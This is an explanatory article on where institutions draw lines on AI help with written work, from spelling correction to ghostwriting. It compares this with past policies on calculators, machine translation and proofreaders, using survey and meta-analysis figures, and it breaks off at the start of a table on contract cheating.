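# Where to draw the line on AI help with written work, from spellcheck to ghostwriting

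## The kinds of help a writer can take, and the rules made about them

AI writing assistance is help with a text from software that can produce text. The help ranges from correcting a misspelled word to writing the whole piece, and schools, universities, journals and conferences have made rules about how much of it a writer may use. Friends, tutors, translators and paid editors gave most of these kinds of help long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but they were scarcer and slower, and a student usually had to find a different person for each job.

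Rules on AI help are often set at several levels. In England, the regulator Ofqual oversees the exam boards. Its *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises them on what "all reasonable steps" against AI misuse might look like, without creating new requirements. *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), from the boards' Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), tells teachers to accept only work that is the student's own and requires each school to have a malpractice policy that covers AI. University lecturers tend to have more freedom to set their own rules. Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at Berkeley, told Kapoor in a University of California interview that some courses allow AI even in exams and others ban it completely.

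The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations for medical journals. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, it asks each journal to adopt an AI policy and make its authors, editors and reviewers aware of it. Learned societies also make rules for their conferences and journals. Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka (2024) wrote the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rules in *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*, which the ACL's executive approved four times between June 2024 and September 2025.

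### One essay, eight kinds of help

One example is a first-year history student who grew up speaking Spanish and has to write 1,500 words in English on why the British Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. She thinks the prime minister, Robert Peel, had lost faith in the tariffs some years earlier, and that famine in Ireland gave him the opportunity to act.

Software might correct her spelling, changing "Parliment" to "Parliament". It might copy-edit, correcting grammar and tidying phrasing without changing a sentence's structure or content, so that "Peel have doubted the tariffs since years" becomes "Peel had doubted the tariffs for years". Or it might line-edit, rewriting her sentences heavily but leaving her claims and reasoning alone. She could also write the hardest passages in Spanish and have a program translate them.

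Or she might want help with the history. A chatbot can search for sources and return a list of books and parliamentary speeches. It can propose an outline, give feedback on her draft, or write one paragraph, say 150 words on what the Corn Laws were. She can also paste in the essay question and submit the 1,500 words that come back. This last kind of help is ghostwriting, which means producing the substance and wording of a text that another person submits as her own.

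| Help | AI wording left in the essay | Thinking it may replace |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Single words | None |
| Copy-editing | Scattered phrases | Very little |
| Line editing | Most sentences | The choice of expression, and sometimes a shade of meaning |
| Translation | Every word of the translated passages | Composing in English, but none of the history |
| Source search | None | Deciding what evidence to look for |
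| Outline and feedback | None | Possibly the whole argument |
| One drafted paragraph | About a tenth of the essay | Little if it gives background, a lot if it weighs the causes |
| Whole draft | All of it | Nearly all |

The amount of AI wording in an essay does not show how many of its ideas came from AI. If a student uses a chatbot to translate her work, the essay can contain hundreds of words of retained text, meaning AI wording that stays in the submitted work, even though every claim is hers. An outline is process-only help and leaves no AI wording in the essay. But if she asked for the outline before she had read anything, and it included the idea that Peel changed his mind before the famine, then the best idea in the essay came from the chatbot. A marker comparing the chatbot's output with her essay word by word would object to the translation and miss the outline.

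Guidance for teachers still often ranks AI help on a single scale. In *Classroom AI Use*, Miller orders eleven practices from "more AI creation" to "more human work" and asks teachers where they would draw the line. Asking AI for feedback on one's own draft comes tenth, next to using no help at all. Having AI write a rival draft and taking its best ideas comes seventh, closer to the human end than using AI as a "writing coach", which comes fifth. One could defend either order, depending on what the coach does. The list omits translation and grammar correction, which the history student probably needs most. It seems fine for starting a staff-room discussion, but using it to set a rule, such as "nothing above step eight", would settle questions that nobody had discussed.

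*Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) sorts uses of AI by risk. Its "amber" category, which calls for human oversight and disclosure, includes "extensive copy editing" as well as suggesting an experimental approach and comparing results with the existing literature. Copy editing leaves AI wording in the text, while the other two uses may supply ideas. In *Disclosure Will Fail If AI Use Feels Like Confession* (2026), Loughborough University's Centre for AI in Education takes a similar position on teaching, arguing that the value and risk of AI depend on what it does in the course of the work.

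### How many students use AI, and for what

Students mostly report using AI for help that need not put any AI-written text in their work. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates. About 95% used AI for something, and 94% had used it for assessed work.

| Use of AI for assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
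|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting research ideas | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text, then editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Including AI text directly | 12% | 15% |

The share of students in the last row is small but has grown fast, from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% now. In answer to a separate question about AI use for any purpose, study or otherwise, 37% said they had used it to improve their writing, with tools such as Grammarly, and 31% for translation or language support.

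"Nearly everyone" may still be too strong. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that 32% of more than 6,000 students surveyed at seven UK universities said they did not use AI in their studies. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions, because Stephenson and Armstrong's respondents saw a list of specific uses, including searching the internet with AI, and someone who thinks of herself as a non-user could well tick one of those. Non-native English speakers were the heaviest users in the larger survey, with 32% using AI daily and another 34% weekly, so the student with the Corn Laws essay is typical.

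In the biggest American survey, Kapoor reports, about two-thirds of more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities used generative AI in spring 2024. Chirikov, who ran the study, said the data felt "from a past life already".

### Why naming a tool no longer works

A rule that allowed spellcheck but banned ChatGPT once worked because the two were different programs. The makers of writing software have since merged them. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would drop Word's separate feature for rewriting sentences after October 1, 2025, and directed users to its AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word* now describes a single pane where a user can start a draft from a prompt, make an outline, tighten a passage or "pressure-test ideas". Copilot can also correct the spelling and grammar of a whole document at once, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft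 365 Copilot in Word Online Now Fixes Grammar in One Click*.

Google Docs has changed in the same way. Google (2026) announced in April that Docs can generate a formatted first draft from a user's files and emails and from the web, and that users can type requests for edits into a bar at the bottom of the page. The sample requests in Google's *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs* include "Add evidence to my Research section" and "Suggest places where I can better defend my argument." The same set of features includes a button for rephrasing a sentence.

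Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac* lists Proofread and Rewrite in the same menu as Compose, which has ChatGPT write new text. Apple may also be phasing out the separate buttons. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026), Apple removed the panel of buttons from a June test version of its phone software, and users instead type requests in ordinary language, whether for proofreading or new text.

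The specialist products now do more than their original jobs. DeepL, a translation company, sells a writing assistant that offers corrections and alternative wording, and also promotes it for "developing better ideas". Grammarly's *Deliver your best work with AI agents* advertises a proofreader, a paraphraser, a citation finder and a tool that estimates the grade a piece will get. It also advertises an AI detector and a "humanizer" to make AI-assisted writing sound more natural. In March 2026, Chapman University's *Grammarly AI Agents Now Available to the Chapman Community* announced that all students and staff could use these agents.

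A lecturer who writes "Grammarly is allowed" therefore permits at least five of the eight kinds of help: spelling, copy-editing, line editing, source search and feedback. A rule of "no ChatGPT" forbids the history student to check her commas with ChatGPT but lets her get a full draft from Google Docs. Chirikov told Kapoor that the temptation is there even with an ordinary grammar tool, where "you're just one click away from AI rewriting the whole piece".

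The features of a named product also depend on the user's plan. According to a support page titled *Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft removed the Copilot button from Word on April 15, 2026 for users without a paid Copilot licence, though they can still get drafts from a separate chat page. Google likewise limits its new drafting features to certain plans. Under a rule of "Word or Docs only", two students in the same seminar could therefore have access to quite different help.

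### Bright-line rules and standards

"No AI" is a bright-line rule. It depends only on whether the writer used AI, which leaves no room for judgement. "The work must be your own" is a standard, which states an aim and requires someone to judge in each case whether the work meets it.

The usual account of the trade-off between rules and standards comes from legal economics. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules typically take more work to create, while standards take more work afterwards, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

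The choice between a detailed rule and a standard depends heavily on the number of doubtful cases. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a history department needs 20 hours to agree on a detailed rule and 2 to agree on a standard, and that each doubtful essay then takes 1 hour to judge under the rule and 3 under the standard. With *n* doubtful essays, the rule takes 20 + *n* hours and the standard 2 + 3*n*, so the rule takes less time once *n* is above nine. A department that marks hundreds of essays a year should probably write a detailed rule, while a tutor with a class of twelve probably needs only a standard.

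A "No AI" rule is quick to write because its author has not decided what it should cover. It forbids the history student from correcting her spelling with a language model, but it doesn't forbid her cousin from writing the essay for her. Lawyers call the first fault overinclusiveness and the second underinclusiveness. More detail can reduce both, and Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question from whether the rule-maker decides the content beforehand or leaves it to the judge. ACL, for instance, decides the content beforehand and in some detail, with separate provisions for polishing the author's own language, predictive typing, literature search and "low-novelty text" about existing ideas.

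JCQ requires work to be in students' "own words" and to reflect their "own independent work". The student's translated paragraphs arguably fail the first test and pass the second, and she has to guess which one her teacher cares about. Which test should count depends on what the essay has to show, so it would differ between an English composition course and a history course.

The calculation above also assumes that someone can find out what the writer did. "No AI" is easy to enforce in an exam room, where an invigilator can see the desk. When a student writes an essay at home over two weeks, only the student knows whether they used AI. Ofqual sees the greatest risk to assessment where acceptable use is "unclear or difficult to monitor". Standards are more likely to be unclear, while bright-line rules are difficult to monitor for work done at home.

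### Permission, disclosure and authorship

Whether a writer may use AI, whether she must report it, and who counts as the author are separate questions, and people can easily mistake a rule about one for a rule about all three.

Authors don't always have to report the help they are allowed to use. ACL lets them use spelling and grammar checkers without disclosing it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists, permits much more but has a stricter reporting rule. Under ACM's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, authors may have AI create content, but must disclose it fully in the paper. A publisher can also change what authors must report without changing what they may do. Springer Nature used to exempt AI copy-editing from the statement in which authors declare how they used AI. In *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*,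 the publisher now asks authors to declare it.

Some uses of AI are forbidden even when the writer discloses them. Under rules that the medical journal JAMA updated in 2026, authors must not use AI to generate references and should not use it to generate opinion pieces or letters to the editor, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026).

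School exam rules also limit the credit a student can get for text written by AI. Suppose the Corn Laws essay were coursework under JCQ rules and the student included a paragraph from a chatbot. She would have to mark the passage, name the tool and the date, and attach a copy of her questions and the output with a short explanation of how she used it. Even if this kept her within the rules, she would still get no credit for the paragraph, because she would not have shown that she can meet the marking criteria herself.

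Journals largely agree on authorship. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* rules out listing a chatbot as an author because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The same guidance warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* says each human author should meet four criteria, including approval of the final manuscript, and be able to take public responsibility for the work.

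Requiring authors to take responsibility for a paper rules out listing a chatbot as an author. The requirement is much less help in deciding how much of the writing a human author can hand over, since a researcher who has checked every line can take responsibility for sentences she did not write. A history student could likewise check every date in a ghostwritten essay, agree with every claim and answer for all of it, but her tutor would still not know whether she can write an essay herself.

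## How schools dealt with calculators and machine translation

When a pupil gets a correct answer from a calculator, her mathematics teacher can't tell whether she could have worked it out herself, and a ghostwritten essay raises the same doubt about her writing. Schools have had to make rules about calculators since the mid-1970s, when they became cheap. Language teachers have had a similar problem since free translation websites appeared in the late 1990s, and their attempts to keep pupils from using them for homework are probably the closest precedent for today's rules on AI writing.

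### Calculators in the classroom

The first pocket calculators cost hundreds of dollars, but by 1976 some models sold for $8, according to the National Education Policy Center. EdTech Magazine's *TI-30 Launched Electronic Calculating in the Math Classroom* (2016) reports that in 1975 the US National Advisory Committee on Mathematical Education had already proposed calculators for classwork and exams from eighth grade, when students are about 13. A rule based on age is easy to apply, but this one didn't depend on what the student was trying to learn.

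The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, an American association, proposed that calculator use should depend on the purpose of the work. *Calculators in the Classroom* (1979) encouraged teachers to use calculators but held that students would still have to learn to calculate. *Agenda for Action* (1980) recommended access to calculators for all students throughout their schooling, though teachers of the early grades would still spend much of their time on number skills without them. Calculators should become available "when the burden of lengthy computations outweighs the educational contribution of the process".

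This is a standard, so a teacher has to judge each case. Suppose two students need to divide 4,368 by 52. One is nine and learning long division, so a calculator would defeat the purpose of the lesson. The other is fifteen and wants an average speed, and for her the long division is mostly a waste of time. The council also wanted students to learn to judge when a calculator was sensible, and it expected schools to plan for students using calculators at home.

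Many teachers were slower to accept calculators than their association was. *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (Suydam, 1981) still found resistance in schools, although price and availability were largely no longer obstacles. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) cites figures Suydam published in 1982, showing that fewer than 20% of elementary teachers and fewer than 36% of high-school teachers let students use calculators in mathematics lessons.

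In April 1986, according to Mathematical Mysteries' *History*, a group of mathematics teachers led by the textbook writer John Saxon picketed the council's conference in Washington because the council supported calculators in all grades. The protesters wanted students to master arithmetic by hand first and warned that early use would produce "calcuholics". One of their signs read "Turn off until upper grades". The council also wanted young children to do a good deal of arithmetic without a machine, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how long that stage should last.

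Parents resisted too. In the Los Angeles Times article *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, Suydam said that parents who insisted on computers for their schools often opposed calculators. Some state school chiefs were still objecting in 1988, according to Education Week's *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn’t Add Up, Some Chiefs Say*. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Calculators and Computers* reports that in a 1990 national assessment, 47% of fourth-graders and 22% of eighth-graders had teachers who said they never asked them to use a calculator in mathematics. So a decade after the council's recommendation, students' access to calculators still depended heavily on their teachers.

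### Calculators and spellcheckers in exams

A national exam can't leave the decision about calculators to each teacher. The College Board banned them from the SAT, a test for admission to American colleges, until 1994. Its trustees had voted to allow them in 1990, as Pitsch (1990) reported in *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring ’94 Test*. By 1995 the board was recommending that students use calculators, according to Education Week (1995).

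The College Board changed the questions along with its calculator rule. Education Week (1994) reported that for ten of the mathematics questions, students now had to work out an answer and enter it on a grid instead of choosing one from a list. Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, studied how optional calculators affected the difficulty of SAT questions, including some that had become unsuitable. An extreme, invented example is "What is 17 × 24?", which no longer tests multiplication if the student uses a calculator.

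The word "calculator" soon covered very different devices. Ellington notes that the graphing calculators that reached classrooms in the 1990s had the power of a small computer, so SAT candidates can bring only certain models. In *Which TI Calculator for the SAT® and Why?*, Texas Instruments lists its approved models and reminds students that they may not share a calculator or take it out during the reading and writing sections. The list is long and somewhat arbitrary, but an invigilator can enforce it by checking the model name on each calculator.

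Other exams allow calculators in only some parts. England's GCSE mathematics, which most pupils take at 16, has one paper without calculators and two with them. The SAT also had a no-calculator section from 2016 until it moved to computers. This lets examiners test both arithmetic and problem solving without deciding which matters more, although they still have to decide which questions belong in which part.

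The digital SAT no longer has separate calculator and no-calculator sections, and it provides an on-screen calculator, according to Manhattan Review's *Changes to the SAT in 2024*. Every candidate now has at least that calculator, whatever her family can afford. A school that wanted to allow AI in an exam could similarly supply one approved tool, so that students with different subscriptions wouldn't get different help.

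Exam boards treat spellcheckers much as they treat calculators. In GCSE and A-level exams, candidates who type their answers normally do so with the spellchecker off. A school can arrange for a candidate whose disability affects her spelling to have it on. She can still earn the marks for content, but not those for spelling, because the software would have corrected her errors.

### Did calculators weaken students' arithmetic?

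Saxon feared that students who relied on calculators would be unable to do without them. Researchers could test this by teaching the same material to two groups, one with calculators and one without, and then giving both groups a test. The result shows what the first group can do alone only if those students put their calculators away for the test; otherwise it shows how well they perform with the device.

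Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, pooled 79 such reports from 1969 to 1982, and published the results in a journal with Donald Dessart in 1986. The reports used different tests, so Hembree converted their results into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average:

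effect size = (average with calculators − average without) ÷ standard deviation

For example, if the calculator group averaged 65 marks and the other group 60, with a standard deviation of 10, the effect size would be 0.5. Hembree calculated 529 effect sizes. Ellington later repeated the analysis with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000, which gave 307 effect sizes, and published a journal version in 2003. The table compares their findings for basic skills (mainly calculation) and for problem solving.

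| Review | Students kept calculators for the test | Students took the test without calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Hembree | Low- and average-ability students improved in both skills; high-ability students improved only in problem solving | Average students improved in both skills, except in fourth grade; low- and high-ability students neither gained nor lost |
| Ellington | Students of all grades and abilities improved in both skills | Problem solving improved in all grades; basic skills improved for low-ability students and average high-school students, and stayed the same for the rest |

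Saxon's fear concerns the right-hand column, where the results mostly count against him. The exception is in Hembree's data, where sustained calculator use in fourth grade appeared to damage students' basic skills. Children that age are still learning written arithmetic, so the finding fits the council's own test fairly well. It did not reappear in Ellington's review, where average students up to eighth grade were neither better nor worse off.

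The two reviews also reach different conclusions about weaker students. Hembree found that these students improved only while they had a calculator, whereas Ellington found that they also calculated better without one. Teaching may have changed between the two periods, or the difference may come from which studies were available. Hembree had few studies from the first three years of school, and Ellington found too few to determine whether any gains lasted or carried over to new kinds of problem.

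Other reviews are broadly reassuring. Roberts reviewed 34 studies in *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (1980) and found support for gains in computation, especially where students could also use calculators in the test, but very little evidence that they understood the concepts better. More recently, England's Education Endowment Foundation concluded that using calculators in lessons does not erode pupils' skills and may improve their problem solving, according to The Key's *EEF*.

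Ellington recommended calculators in tests as well as lessons, because the benefits were largest there. This argument is weaker than the rest of the review. Students will nearly always calculate better with a calculator, so higher scores are a reason to allow calculators only if the test is not meant to show whether students can calculate without them.

### Banning translation software from homework

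Machine translation is software that translates text from one language into another. Universities first gained access to it in the mid-1980s, according to *Machine translation and language teaching and learning* (Jolley and Maimone, 2025), and free services such as Babel Fish and Google Translate later made it widely available to students. A student writing a Spanish composition at home can use it to do most of the work that the teacher meant as practice.

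Students of Spanish at Duke University in North Carolina had to promise not to use "any computer software that compromises my learning process", including translation programs. This combined a general standard with a ban on a particular kind of software. Clifford, Merschel and Munné, who taught languages at Duke, suspected that many students were breaking the promise, and asked them about it for *Surveying the Landscape* (2013).

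In 2011, researchers gave an anonymous paper questionnaire to 356 students of Spanish during class, and 76% said they had used machine translation in some way. The next year, the researchers gave a longer online survey, also in class, to students of Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. Of the 905 who answered, only 12% said they never used machine translation for their current course, while 39% used it sometimes and 32% often.

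Most students said they used it much as they would a dictionary:

| Length of text translated | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Individual words | 89% |
| Phrases of up to five words | 62% |
| Full sentences | 16% |
| Short paragraphs | 7% |

These figures don't show that 88% of the students seriously cheated. Clifford and colleagues warn that some respondents probably counted online dictionaries as machine translation, which would inflate the total. Others may have underreported their use because they knew the policy. The students were also fairly critical of the software, and 91% of users had noticed mistakes in its output.

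Their teachers took a harder view. Clifford and colleagues also surveyed 43 language teachers at Duke and other American universities, and 77% disapproved of students using machine translation, while none approved. But they disagreed about whether it was cheating. About 42% said yes, 21% said no, and 37% gave another answer, most often that it depended on the assignment and how the student used the tool.

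The written policies varied just as much. One banned translation programs from graded work only. Another set a mark of zero for a first offence and referral to the college authorities for a second. A third, in red type, also banned computerised dictionaries. Most students said they were using the translation software as a dictionary. A student taking two languages could have broken the rules in one course by looking up a word, which the other course treated as good practice.

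Later surveys found at least as much use. Jolley and Maimone (2022) reviewed several of them in *Thirty Years of Machine Translation in Language Teaching and Learning*. In their own 2015 survey, nearly 98% of students of Spanish had used machine translation. O'Neill surveyed 310 students of Spanish or French in 2019 and found that about 82% used it at least sometimes for ungraded work and 88% for graded work. Grading evidently did not discourage students from using the software, though it may have made them more careful about mistakes.

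Researchers who watched students instead of asking them about their habits got mixed results. Farzi recorded students of English and found that they had described their habits accurately. But when Fredholm recorded Swedish secondary pupils writing in Spanish, 63% used Google Translate to produce half or more of the text. Less proficient learners also tend to translate longer stretches, so the students who would learn the most from writing sentences themselves may be the least likely to do it.

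### Teachers' attempts to spot it

At first, teachers tried to detect machine translation by looking for its mistakes. The software left words untranslated, mangled idioms and turned people's surnames into ordinary nouns. One policy in the Duke survey called its use "painfully obvious". Another teacher told students that he or she could always recognise machine translation, but admitted to the researchers, "I am not as sure as I pretend to be".

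Teachers could not reliably detect machine translation. In a 2013 study by O'Neill, which Jolley and Maimone describe, raters correctly judged whether students of French had used a translator 71% of the time. At that rate, a teacher would misjudge about nine students in a class of 30. In 2019, Innes gave 17 English teachers in Japan the easier task of comparing a learner's translation of an article with Google's, side by side. They identified Google's version 74% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

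The signs of machine translation changed as the software improved. Google Translate moved to neural networks in 2016, and researchers began advising teachers to look for writing that was too good for the student, such as verb tenses the class had not yet studied. This makes some sense in a beginners' course, where the teacher knows exactly what the class has covered, but it can also lead to false accusations against students who have read ahead or speak the language with family.

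*Looks like google to me* (Maimone and Jolley, 2023) found no significant relation between how long teachers had taught and how well they detected machine translation in Spanish writing. The teachers were correct about 73% of the time. Software that analysed the same texts did far better, according to *Automated detection of machine translation use in L2 Spanish writing* (Maimone, Jolley and Restrepo Ramos, 2025). But this came at least two decades after students gained access to free machine translation, and by then they could also use ChatGPT.

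### From bans to teaching its use

For some years, most published advice assumed that a ban was right and explained how to enforce it. Jolley and Maimone sum up this approach as "detect-react-prevent". Steding, for instance, advised teachers in 2009 to learn the kinds of mistakes each student makes, to have students sign a statement of authorship, and to set tasks where a translator would be of little use. Harris suggested that suspected students redo the assignment.

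From about 2016, more researchers recommended teaching students how to use machine translation well. Some thought students could notice how two languages differ by, for example, correcting a faulty machine translation. Others had concluded that banning something free and instantly available was pointless. Clifford and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2013 and wanted to reconsider Duke's policy. Students would probably have welcomed this, since 91% of those Niño surveyed in 2020 said they would object to a ban.

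The evidence on whether machine translation helps people learn a language is poor. Students who use it write longer and more accurate texts. In 2019, O'Neill ran an experiment much like the calculator studies, using more than 1,000 French and Spanish compositions. Some students had Google Translate, some had an online dictionary, and a control group had neither. Some of the students with a tool were also trained to use it.

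The trained students wrote significantly better compositions than the others while they had their tools. When O'Neill took the tools away, the students who had trained with Google Translate did significantly worse than the other groups, although the difference had disappeared by a later test. An earlier experiment by O'Neill and one by Fredholm found no difference once the students had to write without help.

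These studies measured learning only through short pieces of writing, so they may have missed gains in reading or grammar. Hembree and Ellington found that some groups of students who used calculators kept their improvement after putting them away, but none of these experiments found the same for machine translation. Schoonmaker-Gates and Kupatadze (2026), in *Machine Translation and L2 Anxiety Among L2 Learners*, also cite research suggesting that it has little or no benefit for language acquisition. The case for teaching students to use the software therefore rests mostly on the failure of bans and on the software's usefulness after graduation.

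Carré, Kenny and colleagues (2022) count it as cheating if a student secretly uses machine translation where it is forbidden. Where nobody has forbidden it, they still count it as dishonest if the student conceals it and means to pass the output off as her own writing. On this view, dropping a ban does not make every use honest, and students whose teacher has no policy may not know that a rule still applies.

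### How far the calculator comparison goes

People who defend comparing AI to calculators usually say that panic over calculators gave way to acceptance. A College Board article on AI in education treats the "Great Calculator Panic of the 1980s and '90s" as typical of how people react to new technology, though it also acknowledges that AI brings many hazards. Clifford and colleagues made the same argument about machine translation. They wrote that teachers had once expected calculators to destroy mathematical skill, but then had to find good ways to teach with them because the devices were everywhere.

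Some teachers in their survey drew the opposite lesson. One feared that students would never develop as writers and added, "think: calculators and basic math". Another, about to retire after 31 years of teaching, thought students were more eager than ever to avoid effort. This teacher put machine translation in the same category as buying essays online or having a tutor write the assignment.

Early fears about calculators were mostly wrong, but schools and examiners allowed calculators only for some tasks. Many pupils in England still sit an exam paper without one. Some universities now propose a similar division for AI, with supervised assessments in one "lane" and open use of AI in the other.

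Calculators were also easier to make rules about because most of them do one bounded task. A student with a basic calculator still has to decide what to divide by what, and in a problem-solving test that decision is most of what the examiner wants to see. A chatbot can take the whole question and return the reasoning along with the answer. The council's 1980 test still works here, but its result depends on the kind of help. For the history student, correcting "Parliment" is a burden with little educational value, while working out whether Peel had changed his mind before the famine is the purpose of the essay.

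Calculator bans held in exam rooms, where a calculator is easy to see, but were less effective elsewhere. In an experiment with sixth-graders, *The effect of the hand-held calculator on mathematics achievement*, the control group was supposed to use only pencil and paper, but ten of its pupils admitted using calculators at home. Excluding them from the analysis made no difference to the results, but the researcher knew about their calculator use only because they reported it.

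Machine translation resembles generative AI more closely than calculators do. Students use it at home for free, and it leaves wording in the finished text that a teacher may not recognise. It also kept improving while teachers were still learning its faults. Jolley and Maimone call it the "game-changing predecessor" of generative AI, and language teachers saw the resemblance early. When ChatGPT alarmed other departments, an article in FLTMAG (2023), a magazine on language teaching and technology, pointed out that language teachers had faced similar questions about Google Translate for years.

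Even the comparison with machine translation makes AI look a little better than it should. A student who translates her own English paragraph has at least decided what she wants to say. A chatbot can write the essay from the question alone, and in that respect it is more like a paid essay writer.

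## How universities dealt with proofreaders and paid essay writers

Before universities made rules about chatbots, they had to decide how much other people could help with a student's essay. Advertisements for proofreading are common on British campuses. A publisher's proofreader looks for typing and grammar errors, but one who works for students may also rewrite their sentences or criticise their argument.

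Some academics more or less insist that students use a proofreader. *What do proofreaders of student writing do to a master's essay?* (Harwood, 2018) describes a supervisor at an Australian university who refused to read a doctoral student's chapters until someone had proofread them. The university's study centre didn't offer proofreading. It gave the student a list of freelancers but couldn't tell her how good they were or how much they would change.

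### Fourteen proofreaders and one essay

Harwood gave the same essay to 14 people who proofread for students at a UK university, and compared what they did to it. The writer was a Chinese student on a master's course in English teaching, who had barely passed with a mark of 50. Much of the grammar was wrong, and in places it was hard to tell what she meant. The proofreaders worked on about 1,800 words, explained their decisions aloud as they went, and gave an interview afterwards. Most were PhD students, teachers or lecturers, and only one had any formal training in proofreading.

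They made between 113 and 472 interventions each, counting comments as well as changes. A freelancer whom Harwood calls Jackie made the most, about one for every four words, and left no comments. She saw her job as editing as well as proofreading, and she often replaced correct wording with something that seemed stronger to her, such as "Therefore" for "So". Moira, who intervened least, mostly wrote codes such as "WW" for "wrong word" and left the student to find the right one.

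Harwood also compared how all 14 proofreaders handled one muddled sentence about exams in China. Helena only underlined it, while Jackie and one other proofreader made 14 changes each. Three proofreaders commented on its argument or content. Harwood doesn't say how many did so across the whole essay, but one of the three, Ana, also told the student elsewhere to "Support your view with more arguments". Helena thought it would be wrong to do the student's work for her, and said she would normally turn down an essay this weak.

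A limit on the number of corrections would rule out Jackie's help, which mostly improved the English, but allow Ana's, even though hers comes closer to what a master's essay on language teaching is supposed to test.

Some of the proofreaders made the essay worse. Andy deleted a distinction between two kinds of feedback that the student had got right, and Linda turned "the experiments these experts employed" into "the experiments these experts have under". In a smaller study by Rebuck, which Harwood describes, one proofreader made only four changes to a set of dissertation extracts, all of them wrong, and was generally happy with her work.

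The essay was poor, and the proofreaders couldn't ask its author what she meant, which most of them would normally do. Both probably widened the range, but most of the proofreaders said they had worked much as usual, and professional editors disagree too. Harwood cites a survey of South African editors by Kruger and Bevan-Dye, in which most accepted copy-editing of student work and rejected changes to its structure or content. Among the stylistic tasks, they disagreed most about line editing, which is rewriting passages to improve the style.

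Proofreading companies were less strict. Lines, who used to run an editing business in Australia, posed as a Saudi PhD student and asked 50 proofreading services whether they would improve any of his ideas and arguments that were wrong. According to Harwood, 44 were willing.

### What a proofreader may change

Universities that wrote rules for proofreaders set different limits. The University of Essex's *University Policy and Guidance on Proofreading of Student Texts* grew out of interviews that Harwood and two colleagues had done with proofreaders. It let proofreaders correct grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure if the student could see each change and decide whether to accept it. The University of Huddersfield's *Human and Computer Proofreading Policy*, last approved in January 2026, lets people point out errors but not correct them. Swansea University has a similar rule for students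 on taught courses, and treats hiring a professional as misconduct.

| Help | University of Essex | University of Huddersfield | Swansea University (taught courses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing out a grammar mistake | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Changing the wording of a sentence | Allowed as a visible suggestion, if the meaning is clear | Forbidden to people, but software may suggest a new version | Forbidden in the text itself |
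| Correcting a fact | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Reorganising paragraphs | Forbidden if substantial | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hiring a professional | Allowed, after consulting the supervisor | Allowed | Forbidden |

If the history student asked a flatmate to check "Peel have doubted the tariffs since years", the Essex rule would let him suggest "Peel had doubted the tariffs for years". At Huddersfield he could only mark the mistake, and at Swansea he could only leave notes or comments. If she had also written that Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1864, none of the three policies would let him correct the date. The universities agree that proofreaders may not correct content, but differ on how they may help with sentences.

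Some of the rules are also unclear. A Huddersfield proofreader may illustrate "how a possible correction could be made" but may not supply the correction for the student to insert. When the mistake is a missing "the", it's hard to see how a proofreader could illustrate the correction without supplying it. Swansea permits basic grammar checkers and advises "extreme caution" with more sophisticated tools, but the same policy lists online grammar software among the professional services it bans. A student would have trouble working out whether she could use Grammarly.

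Huddersfield also allows software to do more than people. It lets a program suggest replacement words or a new version of a single sentence, but doesn't let a friend do either. One can defend this as fair, since every student has access to software and not everyone has a friend who writes good English. But the software may well change the text more. *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* (2025) found that language models reworked vocabulary and sentence structure more extensively than human proofreaders did when correcting second-language writing.

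Davis, in *The grey areas of proofreading*, compared policies and guidance at five UK universities. All five listed more things that proofreaders could not do than things they could, and only one required students to declare that they had used a proofreader. Students also got mixed messages, because tutors urged them to hand in polished work while the policies warned against too much help. Davis recommends that proofreaders flag mistakes without fixing them and that students declare what help they had.

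If a proofreader only flags a mistake, the student must find the correction herself and may learn from it. But a marker who sees only the final essay can't tell whether the proofreader flagged the mistake or corrected it. Huddersfield advises students to keep the original draft and the proofreader's notes, which would help an honest student answer an accusation. Harwood suggested that universities use a sample text to test the people on their lists of approved proofreaders, but conceded that a student could still hire someone else without saying so. Few of the proofreaders in the study seemed to have the university's rules in mind. Two mentioned them, and a third was unsure what they were.

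### How many students submit other people's work

In 2006, two British computing lecturers, Robert Clarke and Thomas Lancaster, coined the term "contract cheating" for students submitting work they had paid someone else to write. The early cases were mostly programming assignments. Later researchers extended the term to essays and other coursework, and to work that a friend or relative does for free.

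Estimates of how many students do it vary widely:

| Evidence | What counted | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
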